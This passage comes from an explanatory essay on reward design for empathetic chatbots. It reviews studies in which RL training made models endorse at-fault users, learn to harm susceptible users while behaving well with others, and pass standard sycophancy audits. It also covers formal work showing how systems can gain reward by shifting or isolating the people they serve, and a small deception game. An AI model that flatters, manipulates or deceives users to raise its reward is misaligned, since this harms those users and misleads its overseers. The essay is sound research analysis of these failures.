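The untrained model endorsed 61% of the blameless people and 34% of those at fault. The z-scores for these rates are 0.28 and −0.41, so *d′* is about 0.69 and *c* is about 0.07.

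Zhang and colleagues found that raising the share of validation-seeking users from zero to 50% lowered the model's criterion (its threshold for endorsing someone) by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other. Discrimination, the model's ability to tell blameless people from those at fault, did not fall, and it rose slightly by most of their measures. If the untrained model shifted by the amounts the first judge found, it would endorse about 79% of the blameless people and 50% of those at fault.

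Teaching the model more about fault would not address the problem, since it can still distinguish the two groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest restoring its earlier threshold for endorsement, for instance by adding simulated users who reward being challenged. They also tried penalizing endorsement, but the results were erratic, and the penalty sometimes lowered endorsement in one run and raised it in another.

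A model with a lower bar for endorsing users also tells blameless people more often that they did nothing wrong, which benefits them. But its endorsement is weaker evidence that a user is blameless. If half of the people who ask are at fault, a user endorsed by the untrained model has a 64% chance of being blameless, compared with 61% for the model with the lower bar. The drop is small because the untrained model was already a poor guide. The larger harm is that about half of the people at fault, instead of a third, are not told what they did wrong.

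### The mood score or the users?

The result for training without validation-seeking users suggests that using a person's mood as the reward does not by itself make a model endorse people who are at fault. The researchers tested this further by replacing the mood score with another language model's rating of the whole conversation, from 1 to 10. That model did not see the user's hidden goal or mood score and had no instructions about agreement. Training on this rating without validation-seeking users again changed endorsement very little. When half of the users in training sought validation, at-fault writers who asked for honesty got 13 points more endorsement than when none did. The difference was 17 points when mood was the reward.

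The judge read users' reactions in the conversation, so its rating could still reflect what they privately wanted. A score that looks more neutral does not protect against this if it depends on how people respond. Models trained with more validation-seeking users also moved further from their starting point, but models that had moved equally far still differed depending on the mix of users they were trained with.

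This is good news for developers who use simulated users, since they can choose the mix, whereas nobody can choose what real users privately want. The result may be less clear-cut for other models. In a smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B, the model's endorsement of at-fault writers who asked for honesty rose by around 20 points when half of the users sought validation, but it also rose by 6 points in one run with no such users.

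Zhang and colleagues trained models in Chinese and tested them in English, on single replies to written posts. They used one family of user simulators, which had to improve the simulated mood of validation-seeking users after they got the replies they wanted. No one has tested whether the same shift occurs with real people or with much larger models.

### When a model targets and when it lowers the bar

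When 2% of users were susceptible, the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to harm those users and treat everyone else properly. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that became more endorsing of all users. The main difference is whether the model can distinguish between users.

Suppose validation-seeking users reward endorsement with 0.9 and candour with 0.3, while the other users reward endorsement with 0.5 and candour with 0.6. Let *q* be the share of validation-seeking users. A model that cannot tell them apart earns, on average,

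endorsing everyone: 0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.4*q*

being candid with everyone: 0.3*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 − 0.3*q*

If a model treats all users alike, endorsement earns more reward than candour once *q* is above one in seven, because the minority's strong preference for endorsement outweighs the majority's slight preference for candour. A model that can tell the two groups apart earns more by endorsing the minority and being candid with the majority. This is true however small *q* is, which is why a model can learn to do it even when *q* is only 2%.

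*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives a mathematical basis for the first case. It proves that when preference data leaves out something that affects people's choices, standard training on that data combines their preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over everyone. The theorem predicts a compromise between users, but not what that compromise will look like in conversation.

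In Zhang and colleagues' training, the user's first message was only a weak indication of whether they sought validation. Predictions based on it were right 63% of the time, after adjusting for the size of the groups, compared with 50% by chance. The model also seldom challenged users, so the reward had few successful challenges to reinforce. During training, the model's endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%.

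When the researchers instead stated the user's goal in words during training, the model mostly learned to target its endorsement at people who wanted validation. In later tests, it endorsed at least 96% of the writers who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault writers with other goals less often than the untrained model did.

| What the model could learn about the user | What it did |
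|---|---|
| Notes on character, with 2% susceptible | Encouraged harmful habits in the susceptible and behaved well with the rest |
| Only how the user responded after an identical opening | Harmful in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |
| A hidden wish for validation | Endorsed everyone more |
| A wish for validation stated in words | Endorsed nearly everyone who stated it and endorsed others less |
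| Nothing needed, because no user could see the booking fail | Misled users in general |

The last row is one reason hiding personal details from the model would not be enough. Carroll points out that a weakness all users share shows up in the ratings themselves. Hiding the details would at least stop the model from using them to target people. Paid raters have some of this protection, since a model usually knows nothing about who will rate its replies.

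It is less clear how obvious a clue has to be. A favourite colour was enough for Williams and colleagues, but when Zhang and colleagues gave each type of user a meaningless tag, the model did not learn to target users. They tried this only once, and training in that run also differed in other ways, so the two results may not conflict.

The two patterns also harm different people. If Zhang and colleagues' trend held down to a 2% share of validation-seeking users, a model that could not identify those users would endorse at-fault writers more often, but by less than one percentage point. A model that could identify them might leave the average almost unchanged and fail those few users nearly every time. Assistants that remember past conversations have more information for identifying them. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens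 broadly.

If Maya's assistant cannot tell that she wants to hear she is blameless, it becomes somewhat more likely to tell all users, including her, that they are blameless. If she has complained to it before about candid answers, it may learn to side with her and be candid with other people.

### What audits detect

Models trained this way can do very well in tests. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 480 conversations in which simulated users tried to mislead the model, became steadily more hostile or demanded unconditional validation. RLVER's best model, trained with written reasoning, scored 0.963, against 0.761 for a model of the same size without RLVER training. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often.

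S K and colleagues also measured how well a model tracked the user's emotional state, separately from how much it improved that state. RLVER's training improved the model's final score, but the trained and untrained models did not differ significantly in tracking. The audit used simulators from a single family and did not check whether the users were at fault, so a high score does not rule out that the model had become more willing to endorse users.

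Endorsing a simulated user's view can also lower their mood score. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a simulated user in a conflict who wanted recognition for their creative work. An RLVER-trained model endorsed the user's hostile account of the conflict, and the mood score fell to 10. The score ended at 45 with an untrained model that repeated general relationship advice, and at 98 with the paper's own model, which recognised the user's effort before encouraging reflection. The example illustrates how taking a user's side can fail to meet their need, though it is a single conversation chosen by the developers of a rival method.

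Zhang and colleagues ran their test on publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. Both judges found that five of the six usable models endorsed at-fault writers who asked for honesty more often than the models they were trained from did. The increase was 3 to 6 points for one version of RLVER. For Kardia-R1, one judge found an increase from 30% to 64%. These models differ from their starting points in many ways, so the comparison cannot show whether the user mix caused the increases. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one did.

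Standard tests did not detect the shift. On a widely used set of sycophancy questions, the Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues trained scored within about 4 points of the untrained model, although their endorsement of at-fault writers had risen by 6 to 25 points. Scores for emotional validation did not rise either, because the measure also counted warm replies that said the writer was at fault. Williams and colleagues' targeted model likewise scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity.

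After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block a release. Such tests can show whether a model has lowered its bar for siding with users only if they compare people known to be at fault with people who are not. They must also include the kinds of users and personal histories that appeared in training, to detect whether the model targets particular kinds of users.

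## Which version of a person should judge the outcome?

An assistant that keeps telling Maya she is blameless may also change how she judges it. In time she may be glad that it took her side, though she might have been dismayed by the idea when she first asked for help. If the reward comes from her own verdict, the designer has to decide whether to use her earlier or later judgment.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem through the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If training rewarded her future satisfaction, the assistant could score best by soothing her worries about her health, because constant reminders to eat well would please her less. Alice would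 end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might be horrified by the outcome.

### A judge who can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible situations, the actions open to the system, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a fixed rule for scoring what happens. Carroll and colleagues add a set of evaluating states, which makes it a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process. An evaluating state, *θ*, covers everything in a person that affects how they would score an event, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model then has two main parts:

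- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that action *a*, in situation *s* and with a person in state *θ*, leads to situation *s*′ and state *θ*′.
- *R_θ*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that a person in state *θ* gives to that step.

An action can change the person as well as the world, and two versions of the same person can rate the same event differently.

The evaluating state should include a person's emotions because they affect ratings. Maya may give a low rating to a response that urges calm when she is furious, but appreciate it the next morning. Methods that learn a reward from people's feedback pick up moods and brief temptations as well as lasting preferences, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will fully separate the two.

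By their definition, a system influences someone if the person's evaluating state develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. There is an incentive to influence if every policy that earns the highest score has this effect. Side effects count, so the incentive can exist even if the system never plans to change anyone.

Treating Maya's mood as one more feature of the situation and keeping a single scoring rule would not remove the need to choose which version of her should judge the outcome. The rule would either have the Maya of each moment judge that moment, which is only one possible answer, or leave the choice of judge open.

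### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original views or returns him to them. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows:

| Who judges | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Altered Bob | −100 | +100 |

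Suppose the Bob who is present when the system acts scores each step. Original Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, and altered Bob scores every later one at +100. Over *H* steps, the total score is −100 + 100(*H* − 1) if the system shows a conspiracy theory at every step, and 10*H* if it does nothing.

| Horizon (steps) | Constant influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
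| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

When the system optimizes over more than two steps, it scores higher by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's enthusiasm after the change is real, so measuring his reactions more accurately would not help.

Carroll and colleagues then apply the same scores to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only the scores must give the same answer for both. To treat them differently, the designer has to add something that isn't in the scores, such as how the change in preferences came about or which version of the person deserves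 more trust.

Adding up the scores also assumes that both versions use the same scale. Original Bob could block the influence by strengthening his objection from −100 to −1,000, but altered Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

In another of their examples, both versions of a person would rather be left alone. The original version gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, while the altered version gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system earns more by going against what both versions prefer, because the altered version gives higher scores for either action. A mood score has the same weakness if a system can change people so that they report higher numbers.

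### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person supplies the scores. In the table, *R*(*θ*, *t*) is the score that version *θ* gives to step *t*. The person is in state *θ*₀ at the start (for Bob, the state with his original views), *θ_t* at step *t* and *θ_H* at the end.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Result for Bob over three steps |
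|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *R*(*θ_t*, *t*) | Influence |
| Final | Σ *R*(*θ_H*, *t*) | Influence |
| Initial | Σ *R*(*θ*₀, *t*) | Do nothing |
| Natural-shift | Σ *R*(*θ*, *t*), averaged over the versions likely at step *t* without the system | Do nothing |
| Constrained | Σ *R*(*θ_t*, *t*), using only policies that leave the person's development unchanged | Do nothing |
| Myopic | *R*(*θ_t*, *t*) for the current step alone | Do nothing |
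| Privileged | Σ *R*(*θ*\*, *t*) for one chosen version *θ*\* | Depends on the version |
| Unambiguously desirable | A total that no version scores below the total for doing nothing | Do nothing |

The case for the real-time objective is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommendation systems trained on clicks over a long period come close to this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are when they click. Bob's case illustrates how the objective fails.

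The final objective relies on hindsight, because people often understand an experience better once it is over. But it gives the system even more freedom to influence them. Altered Bob now scores even the step that altered him, so at a horizon of one step, influencing him earns 100 points and not influencing him earns 10. Ratings that people give after a conversation resemble this objective, as does RLVER's reward, which is the simulated user's mood at the end.

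The initial objective scores every outcome by the person's initial views, so the system gains nothing by winning over their later self. This protects Bob if he starts with his original views. If he starts as a believer in the theories, the system keeps him one, and it would draw him back if he came to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns what he wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to whole populations, where a system tied closely to people's past preferences fits them less well as their circumstances change.

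The initial objective can also push people away from their starting point. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. A system that judges outcomes only by his original preferences would keep him writing.

Under the natural-shift objective, the judge is the person as they would have become without the system. Using this objective therefore means giving up on helping people change for the better in ways they would not have managed alone. It also doesn't solve Derek's case, because he would have stayed ambitious without the system, so the ambitious Derek remains the judge.

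The constrained objective goes further and rules out every policy that alters the person's development. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves only inaction. If emotions are part of the evaluating state, even calming someone down breaks the rule. A designer could instead count mood as part of the situation, which would permit comfort, but the model would then not account for how a good mood raises ratings. Carroll and colleagues leave this choice to the designer.

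A myopic system considers only one step at a time, so it cannot plan to change people so that they judge it more favorably later. It may still change them by accident or for an immediate gain. Standard training on ratings of single replies is myopic if each reply counts as one step, and it can still produce flattery.

Some systems look myopic but act as if they plan ahead. A video service might choose each video by how long it expects the viewer's whole session to last. Carroll and colleagues show that if the service keeps retraining on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead. An assistant that picks each reply by how likely the user is to return could do the same.

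The privileged objective always uses the judgment of one version of the person, such as who they would be if calm and fully informed. This works if the designer picks the right version, but the objective doesn't settle which version that is.

### Why a longer horizon can help or harm

A longer horizon gives a system time to influence people in ways that take many steps, and time for later gains to make up for any early loss in score, as with Bob. It can also bring later harm into the score. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations. A longer horizon may prevent this, which is partly why YouTube tried it. But the same change might let a recommender learn to addict its users.

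One of the paper's examples shows both effects. A system decides at the start whether to influence someone. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the scores turn negative.

| Horizon (steps) | Influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

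Influence increases reward only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer who saw the problem at 10 steps could remove it by shortening the horizon to below 6 steps or lengthening it to more than 15.

Lengthening the horizon works here because the benefits of influence are temporary. Carroll and colleagues prove that it fails when the benefits last. Their theorem covers cases with two versions of a person, predictable outcomes and a change that cannot be undone. If the long-run average score per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system with the real-time objective will influence the person once the horizon is long enough. Over enough steps, any score lost along the way has almost no effect on the average.

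Maya would be such a case if she settled at 80 with only the assistant for company, however much she disliked it at first.

### Three versions of Maya

Suppose three versions of Maya each score the assistant's options from 0 to 100. The candid reply leads her to make up with her sister. The isolating reply makes her content with only the assistant. The endorsing reply leaves her as angry as she is tonight, and so does having no assistant.

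| Who judges (invented scores) | No assistant | Candid | Endorsing | Isolating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya tonight | 40 | 50 | 85 | 20 |
| Maya after making up with her sister | 50 | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| Maya content with only the assistant | 20 | 10 | 60 | 95 |

The initial and myopic objectives both favour the endorsing reply, because tonight's Maya gives it 85. Under the final objective, each reply is scored by the Maya it produces. The isolating reply then scores highest, with 95, compared with 90 for the candid reply and 85 for the endorsing one.

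The real-time objective takes longer to reach the same result. If the assistant always gives the same kind of reply, isolation scores 20 points tonight and 95 in each later conversation. After seven more conversations its total is 685, compared with 680 for each of the other two kinds of reply.

The constrained objective favours the endorsing reply. Maya would have stayed angry without the assistant, and the reply keeps her angry, so it complies with the rule against changing her and scores far better than silence. A ban on changing people therefore doesn't prevent flattery that keeps them as they are. The natural-shift objective also favours endorsement, unless Maya's friends would have talked her into calling her sister within days. In that case, the Maya who had made up with her sister would soon be the judge, and the candid reply would score higher.

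A designer who wanted the candid reply could choose that version of Maya as the judge from the start. But the designer would need a reason to trust her judgment other than her preference for the candid reply.

### A veto for every version

Carroll and colleagues also propose that no version should be worse off, by its own scores, than if the system did not exist. Formally, a policy *π* is unambiguously desirable if

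*EU_θ*(*π*) ≥ *EU_θ*(inaction) for every *θ*

where *EU_θ* is the total score that version *θ* would expect to give. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

A similar idea appears in the debate about nudges, the gentle steering of people's choices by governments. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgement. But a nudge may change the values people use to judge it, as *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses. Carroll and colleagues summarise Pettigrew's stricter test as requiring that people approve of the nudge both before and after it.

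The requirement works well when every version of the person agrees that the present situation is bad. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all consider staying stuck the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career. Bob's original version, however, objects to any influence, so the system must do nothing.

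The assistant must also do nothing for Maya. Maya as she is tonight vetoes isolation, which she scores at 20, against 40 for having no assistant. The Maya who has made up with her sister vetoes endorsement, which she scores at 30, against 50 for having no assistant. Both would accept candour, but the Maya who is content with only the assistant vetoes it, scoring it at 10, against 20 for having no assistant. She would exist only if the assistant had isolated her, but she still has a veto because the rule covers every version of Maya that any policy could bring about.

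People in distress may also veto help. Someone with severe depression may believe that nothing can help, and a bereaved man may feel that being comforted would betray his wife. Each might prefer, for now, to be left alone. Helping them would change the state from which they judge the help, and Carroll and colleagues accept that such change may be the main purpose of a therapy chatbot. They suggest that if only inaction passes the test, developers should reconsider building the system at all. That is reasonable advice about Bob's system, but inaction can also harm a grieving person.

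The comparison with inaction is also hard to define. Without the assistant, Maya might brood alone, phone a friend or open a different chatbot, and each of these would set a different standard.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between caution that may rule out most help and contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their examples are small and invented, and they assume that the system knows the scores every version of a person would give. These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

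### Preferences about change

In Carroll and colleagues' model, people score events but not how they themselves change. Bob can object to seeing conspiracy theories, but he has no direct way to object to becoming someone who enjoys them. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that such objections matter most. These objections are meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them.

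People also care about how their preferences change. Maya might want to become better at hearing criticism, but by talking with her sister rather than by having a chatbot gradually steer her. Ashton and Franklin therefore object to methods that treat every change a system causes as suspect. For instance, an earlier recommender penalised shifts in taste that random recommendations would not have caused, although some users welcome such shifts.

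They propose that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The system could also tell users what it has inferred about their tastes, so they could correct it. Maya's assistant might ask whether she would want to be told if it thought she was partly at fault. Asking would respect a wish for candour that her mood tonight might hide, though she might also say no.

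Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the main objection that a system could change the meta-preferences first and then get consent. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. This stability gives some protection against accidental drift, but less against a system that earns more reward whenever people consent, because training would then favour whatever shifts the meta-preferences.

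If we ask what Maya would want if she were calm and well informed, someone still has to decide that the calm Maya speaks for her better than the angry one. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that the conditions in such ideals, like full information and time to reflect, are themselves meta-preferences.

### Legitimate change

Nora Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it comes about. In her essay series *The Value Change Problem*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. One person might suspect there is more to jazz than they can hear, attend concerts for weeks and come to love it. Another might come to love jazz in a cult that uses coercive persuasion and drugs. Both end up with the same taste, so any difference in legitimacy must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann's provisional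 test is how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who comes to love jazz because an algorithm keeps recommending videos about it falls somewhere in between.

This is a reason to treat the three versions of Maya differently. After the candid reply, she can disagree, ask a friend or decide not to call. The isolating reply cuts her off from the people who might have helped her notice what was happening. If the designer discounts the version of Maya that isolation would produce, the candid reply becomes unambiguously desirable, because both remaining versions prefer it to having no assistant. The endorsing reply may also be objectionable, because it prevents a legitimate change in how she sees the quarrel.

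But the test is hard to apply to people in distress, who may have little control over their recovery. Someone who agrees to take an antidepressant cannot control each step of how it works, yet few people would call the recovery illegitimate. Consent at the start may be enough in that case, but it would not be for someone who freely joined the jazz cult.

Better information can settle some cases. If Maya forgives her sister after learning that her sister had been ill, the later Maya knows more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this from genuine value change, after which a person is neither better informed nor more rational than before. If Maya just came to care less about her family, neither version of her would have a better claim to judge the outcome.

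The latest version of a person can be less thoughtful than an earlier one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked people's moral preferences over several sessions and found that some participants considered fewer features of each case as the sessions went on. It suggests that an AI might do better to ignore that change and follow the preferences people had when they weighed all the information.

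Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply directly to Carroll and colleagues. They object that a rule which nearly always recommends inaction makes alignment trivial, and that systems cannot avoid influencing the people who use them. They would have a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being over the whole course of events, within limits on how it may change the person. Two of the limits are

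Σ *γᵗD*_coh(*t*) ≤ *ε*_coh and *D*_refl ≤ *ε*_refl

*D*_coh measures how much a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values conflict at each step, and *γ* can make later conflict count for less. *D*_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is at the end, looking back over everything that happened. Each *ε* is the amount of conflict or dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

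Like the final objective, the second limit uses the final self's judgment, but only as a veto, so the assistant would earn nothing extra for making Maya more grateful. Still, the Maya who is content with only the assistant would not veto the isolating reply, which she scores at 95.

The first limit might not stop it either. Maya's wish for comfort tonight conflicts with her commitment to her sister, and the assistant could end the conflict by weakening that commitment. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift people's preferences and beliefs, and preventing this outcome would depend mostly on that limit. But a limit strict enough to protect Maya's attachment to her sister might also stop the assistant from helping her become someone who can admit a mistake.

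## Can training remove the incentive to steer feelings?

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving a system no reward for certain changes it causes, rather than limiting how far it may change people. Under this rule, an assistant might still alter how Maya feels about her sister, but it would not score higher for doing so.

The designer must first identify any *delicate* state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate steering. Farquhar and colleagues give political beliefs as an example. There may be no defensible way to rank them, and a designer who had one might not trust it enough to build it into a reward. Feelings seem delicate too. Philosophers disagree about which mood would be good for Maya on the evening of the quarrel, and the companion apps' replies to a goodbye illustrate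 how easily a chatbot can steer someone's emotions.

### Looking for a control incentive

To find out whether a system could gain by steering a delicate state, researchers draw a causal influence diagram. It contains the system's action, the relevant parts of the world and the reward, with arrows from each cause to its effects. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online:

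online or not → attendance → test results

Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision has no effect on who falls ill. The lecturer may therefore have an incentive to control attendance but not illness. In general, a diagram allows a control incentive on something, *X*, exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action through *X* to the reward:

action → *X* → reward

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) explains this incentive as a combination of ability and motive, meaning that the system can influence *X* and doing so raises its reward. A causal path from the system's actions through *X* to its reward shows only that the incentive is possible. For example, a lecturer rewarded for students' test results would have no reason to care about attendance if it made no difference to those results.

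If a recommender is rewarded for every click, the posts it recommends can affect its reward by changing the user's opinions and therefore what the user clicks on. Carey and colleagues point out that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Such a system could therefore gain by making people emotional, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

*CogManip* (2026) offers some evidence that a language model's goals affect its emotional tactics. When researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue outcomes such as a longer conversation or a more dependent user, it used emotional control more often. The model received these goals as instructions, so the experiment does not show what it would learn from a reward.

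The path test is only as reliable as the diagram it uses. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives an example of two diagrams that fit the same statistics equally well, but only the one whose arrows match the real causes shows the incentives correctly.

### Scoring an action as if nothing delicate had changed

Designers can do little to stop replies from influencing people, but they can change what counts towards the reward. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have under some default action. The ordinary score and the path-specific score differ in one term:

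ordinary score of *a* = *U*(*a*, *π*, *Z_a*)

path-specific score of *a* = *U*(*a*, *π*, *Z_ā*)

Here *U* is the total reward, *a* is the action being evaluated and *π* is the policy the system follows afterwards. *Z_a* is the course the delicate state would take after *a*, and *Z_ā* is its course after the default action, *ā*. Everything else in the calculation still depends on *a*. Since *Z_ā* is the same whichever action the system picks, no action can score higher by changing the delicate state.

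In the simplest example that Farquhar and colleagues give, an agent earns a reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person blocks it. Under ordinary training, the agent learns to push the person into the river and take the short way.

The path-specific version treats the person's position as delicate and scores each action as if the person stayed put. Barging then gains the agent nothing, because the person still counts as being in the way when the action is scored, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it can respond to changes in the delicate state without having a reason to cause them.

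Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that acted at random one time in ten, so it sometimes barged by accident. It averaged 1.43 points, or 0.9 with 11 points deducted for barging, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent after the same deduction. A direct penalty for barging would have worked here, but the method is meant for delicate states for which nobody knows how to write the penalty.

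The same calculation applies to the companion apps. In the experiment with Jessie, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral farewell and 3.60 after the curiosity hook. Suppose a developer rewards messages, treats the user's curiosity as delicate and uses the neutral farewell as the default. If the whole difference came from curiosity, the hook would also score 0.23, and training would not favour it.

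### A recommender with less reason to change tastes

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, in an environment taken from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The environment had ten types of user and ten types of article, and the recommender earned 1 point per click. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often. All users became more interested in whatever type of article they saw. The researchers treated these tastes, but not loyalty, as delicate, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good.

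They trained 20 recommenders side by side for 2,000 steps and repeated the whole experiment 100 times. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. Ordinary training favours recommenders that attract predictable users and make their tastes more predictable still. The path-specific version chose the best recommenders by a score that ignored such changes. The researchers tried three defaults:

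- the users' tastes stay as they were at the start
- the tastes develop as they would with random recommendations
- each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step

All three slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts, though random recommendations did marginally better. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Tastes still drifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people the same kind of article more often, so it causes more drift than a random one, even with no incentive to do so.

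### What the method takes for granted

The remaining drift illustrates an assumption that Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which is that accidental influence on the delicate state is unlikely to do harm. They compare a suitable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. It is less clear that a lonely person's feelings are stable. An assistant could make Maya dependent on it just by being helpful every evening, and removing the incentive to steer her feelings would not prevent that.

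The designer also needs a correct causal model and some way to observe the delicate state, which is hard for beliefs and feelings. Even then, experiments usually cannot supply the score. To compute it, the designer must know what would happen if Maya received the candid reply but her feelings developed as if she had received no reply, and she cannot be in both conditions at once. Experiments can supply the score for effects one step ahead, but over several steps an early result can affect the reward both by changing the delicate state and in other ways. If the candid reply leads Maya to phone her sister, the call changes both her feelings and whether the two of them are speaking. A simulation can separate these effects, but its estimate is only as accurate as its model of Maya.

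The default also has to be sensible, because if it came from an assistant that already flattered people, the score would count the feelings produced by flattery as normal.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) describes how the incentive to influence users can return unnoticed. One proposed recommender would be rewarded for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions, so it would gain nothing by changing them. But developers commonly train the click-prediction model on past clicks, which already reflect the influence of earlier recommendations. A recommender trained on those predictions would still adapt to how people change in response to what they see, even though the causal diagram shows no path through their changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on data from users who have each seen only one post. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to learn from each user's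 reaction to a single reply, which would exclude gradual influence but not flattery.

### When the feeling is the target

In all these cases, the delicate state is a means to something else. The recommender gains from changed tastes because they bring clicks, and the agent gains from moving the person because this opens the short path. If the reward is Maya's mood, the delicate state is itself the goal. Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss this kind of reward, but the result follows from their formula. When *U* is *Z*, the path-specific score of every reply is *Z_ā*, the mood she would have had under the default. If her mood without any reply would have been 40, every reply scores 40.

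| Reply (invented figures) | Mood that evening | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 50 | 40 |
| Endorsing | 85 | 40 |
| Isolating | 80 | 40 |

The assistant would comfort a user through the same path it could use to manipulate her feelings, so a rule that blocks the whole path also removes the objective of improving how she feels. Flattery then earns no reward, but neither does anything else, so training has nothing to learn from. Using her mood a month later would not help, because that mood is delicate for the same reasons.

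Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found the same conflict in a small game. One player sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal, and the other uses the signal to bet on the number. The signaller usually scores when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would score more by causing a particular wrong bet. A path-specific objective that removed the signaller's influence over the bet prevented deception, but influencing the bet was the only way to score, so the signaller learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that such an objective also stops a system from learning to persuade or teach.

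A designer who wants to reward comfort therefore has to change the reward or accept a weaker safeguard.

### Rewarding the solution instead of the mood

Suppose the assistant earns 100 points if Maya and her sister are on speaking terms after a month, and none otherwise. Any change in Maya's mood is then a side effect, and the endorsing reply loses its advantage because it does nothing to resolve the quarrel.

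The trouble is that solutions to personal problems often depend on feelings:

kind reply → Maya calms down → she phones her sister → reward

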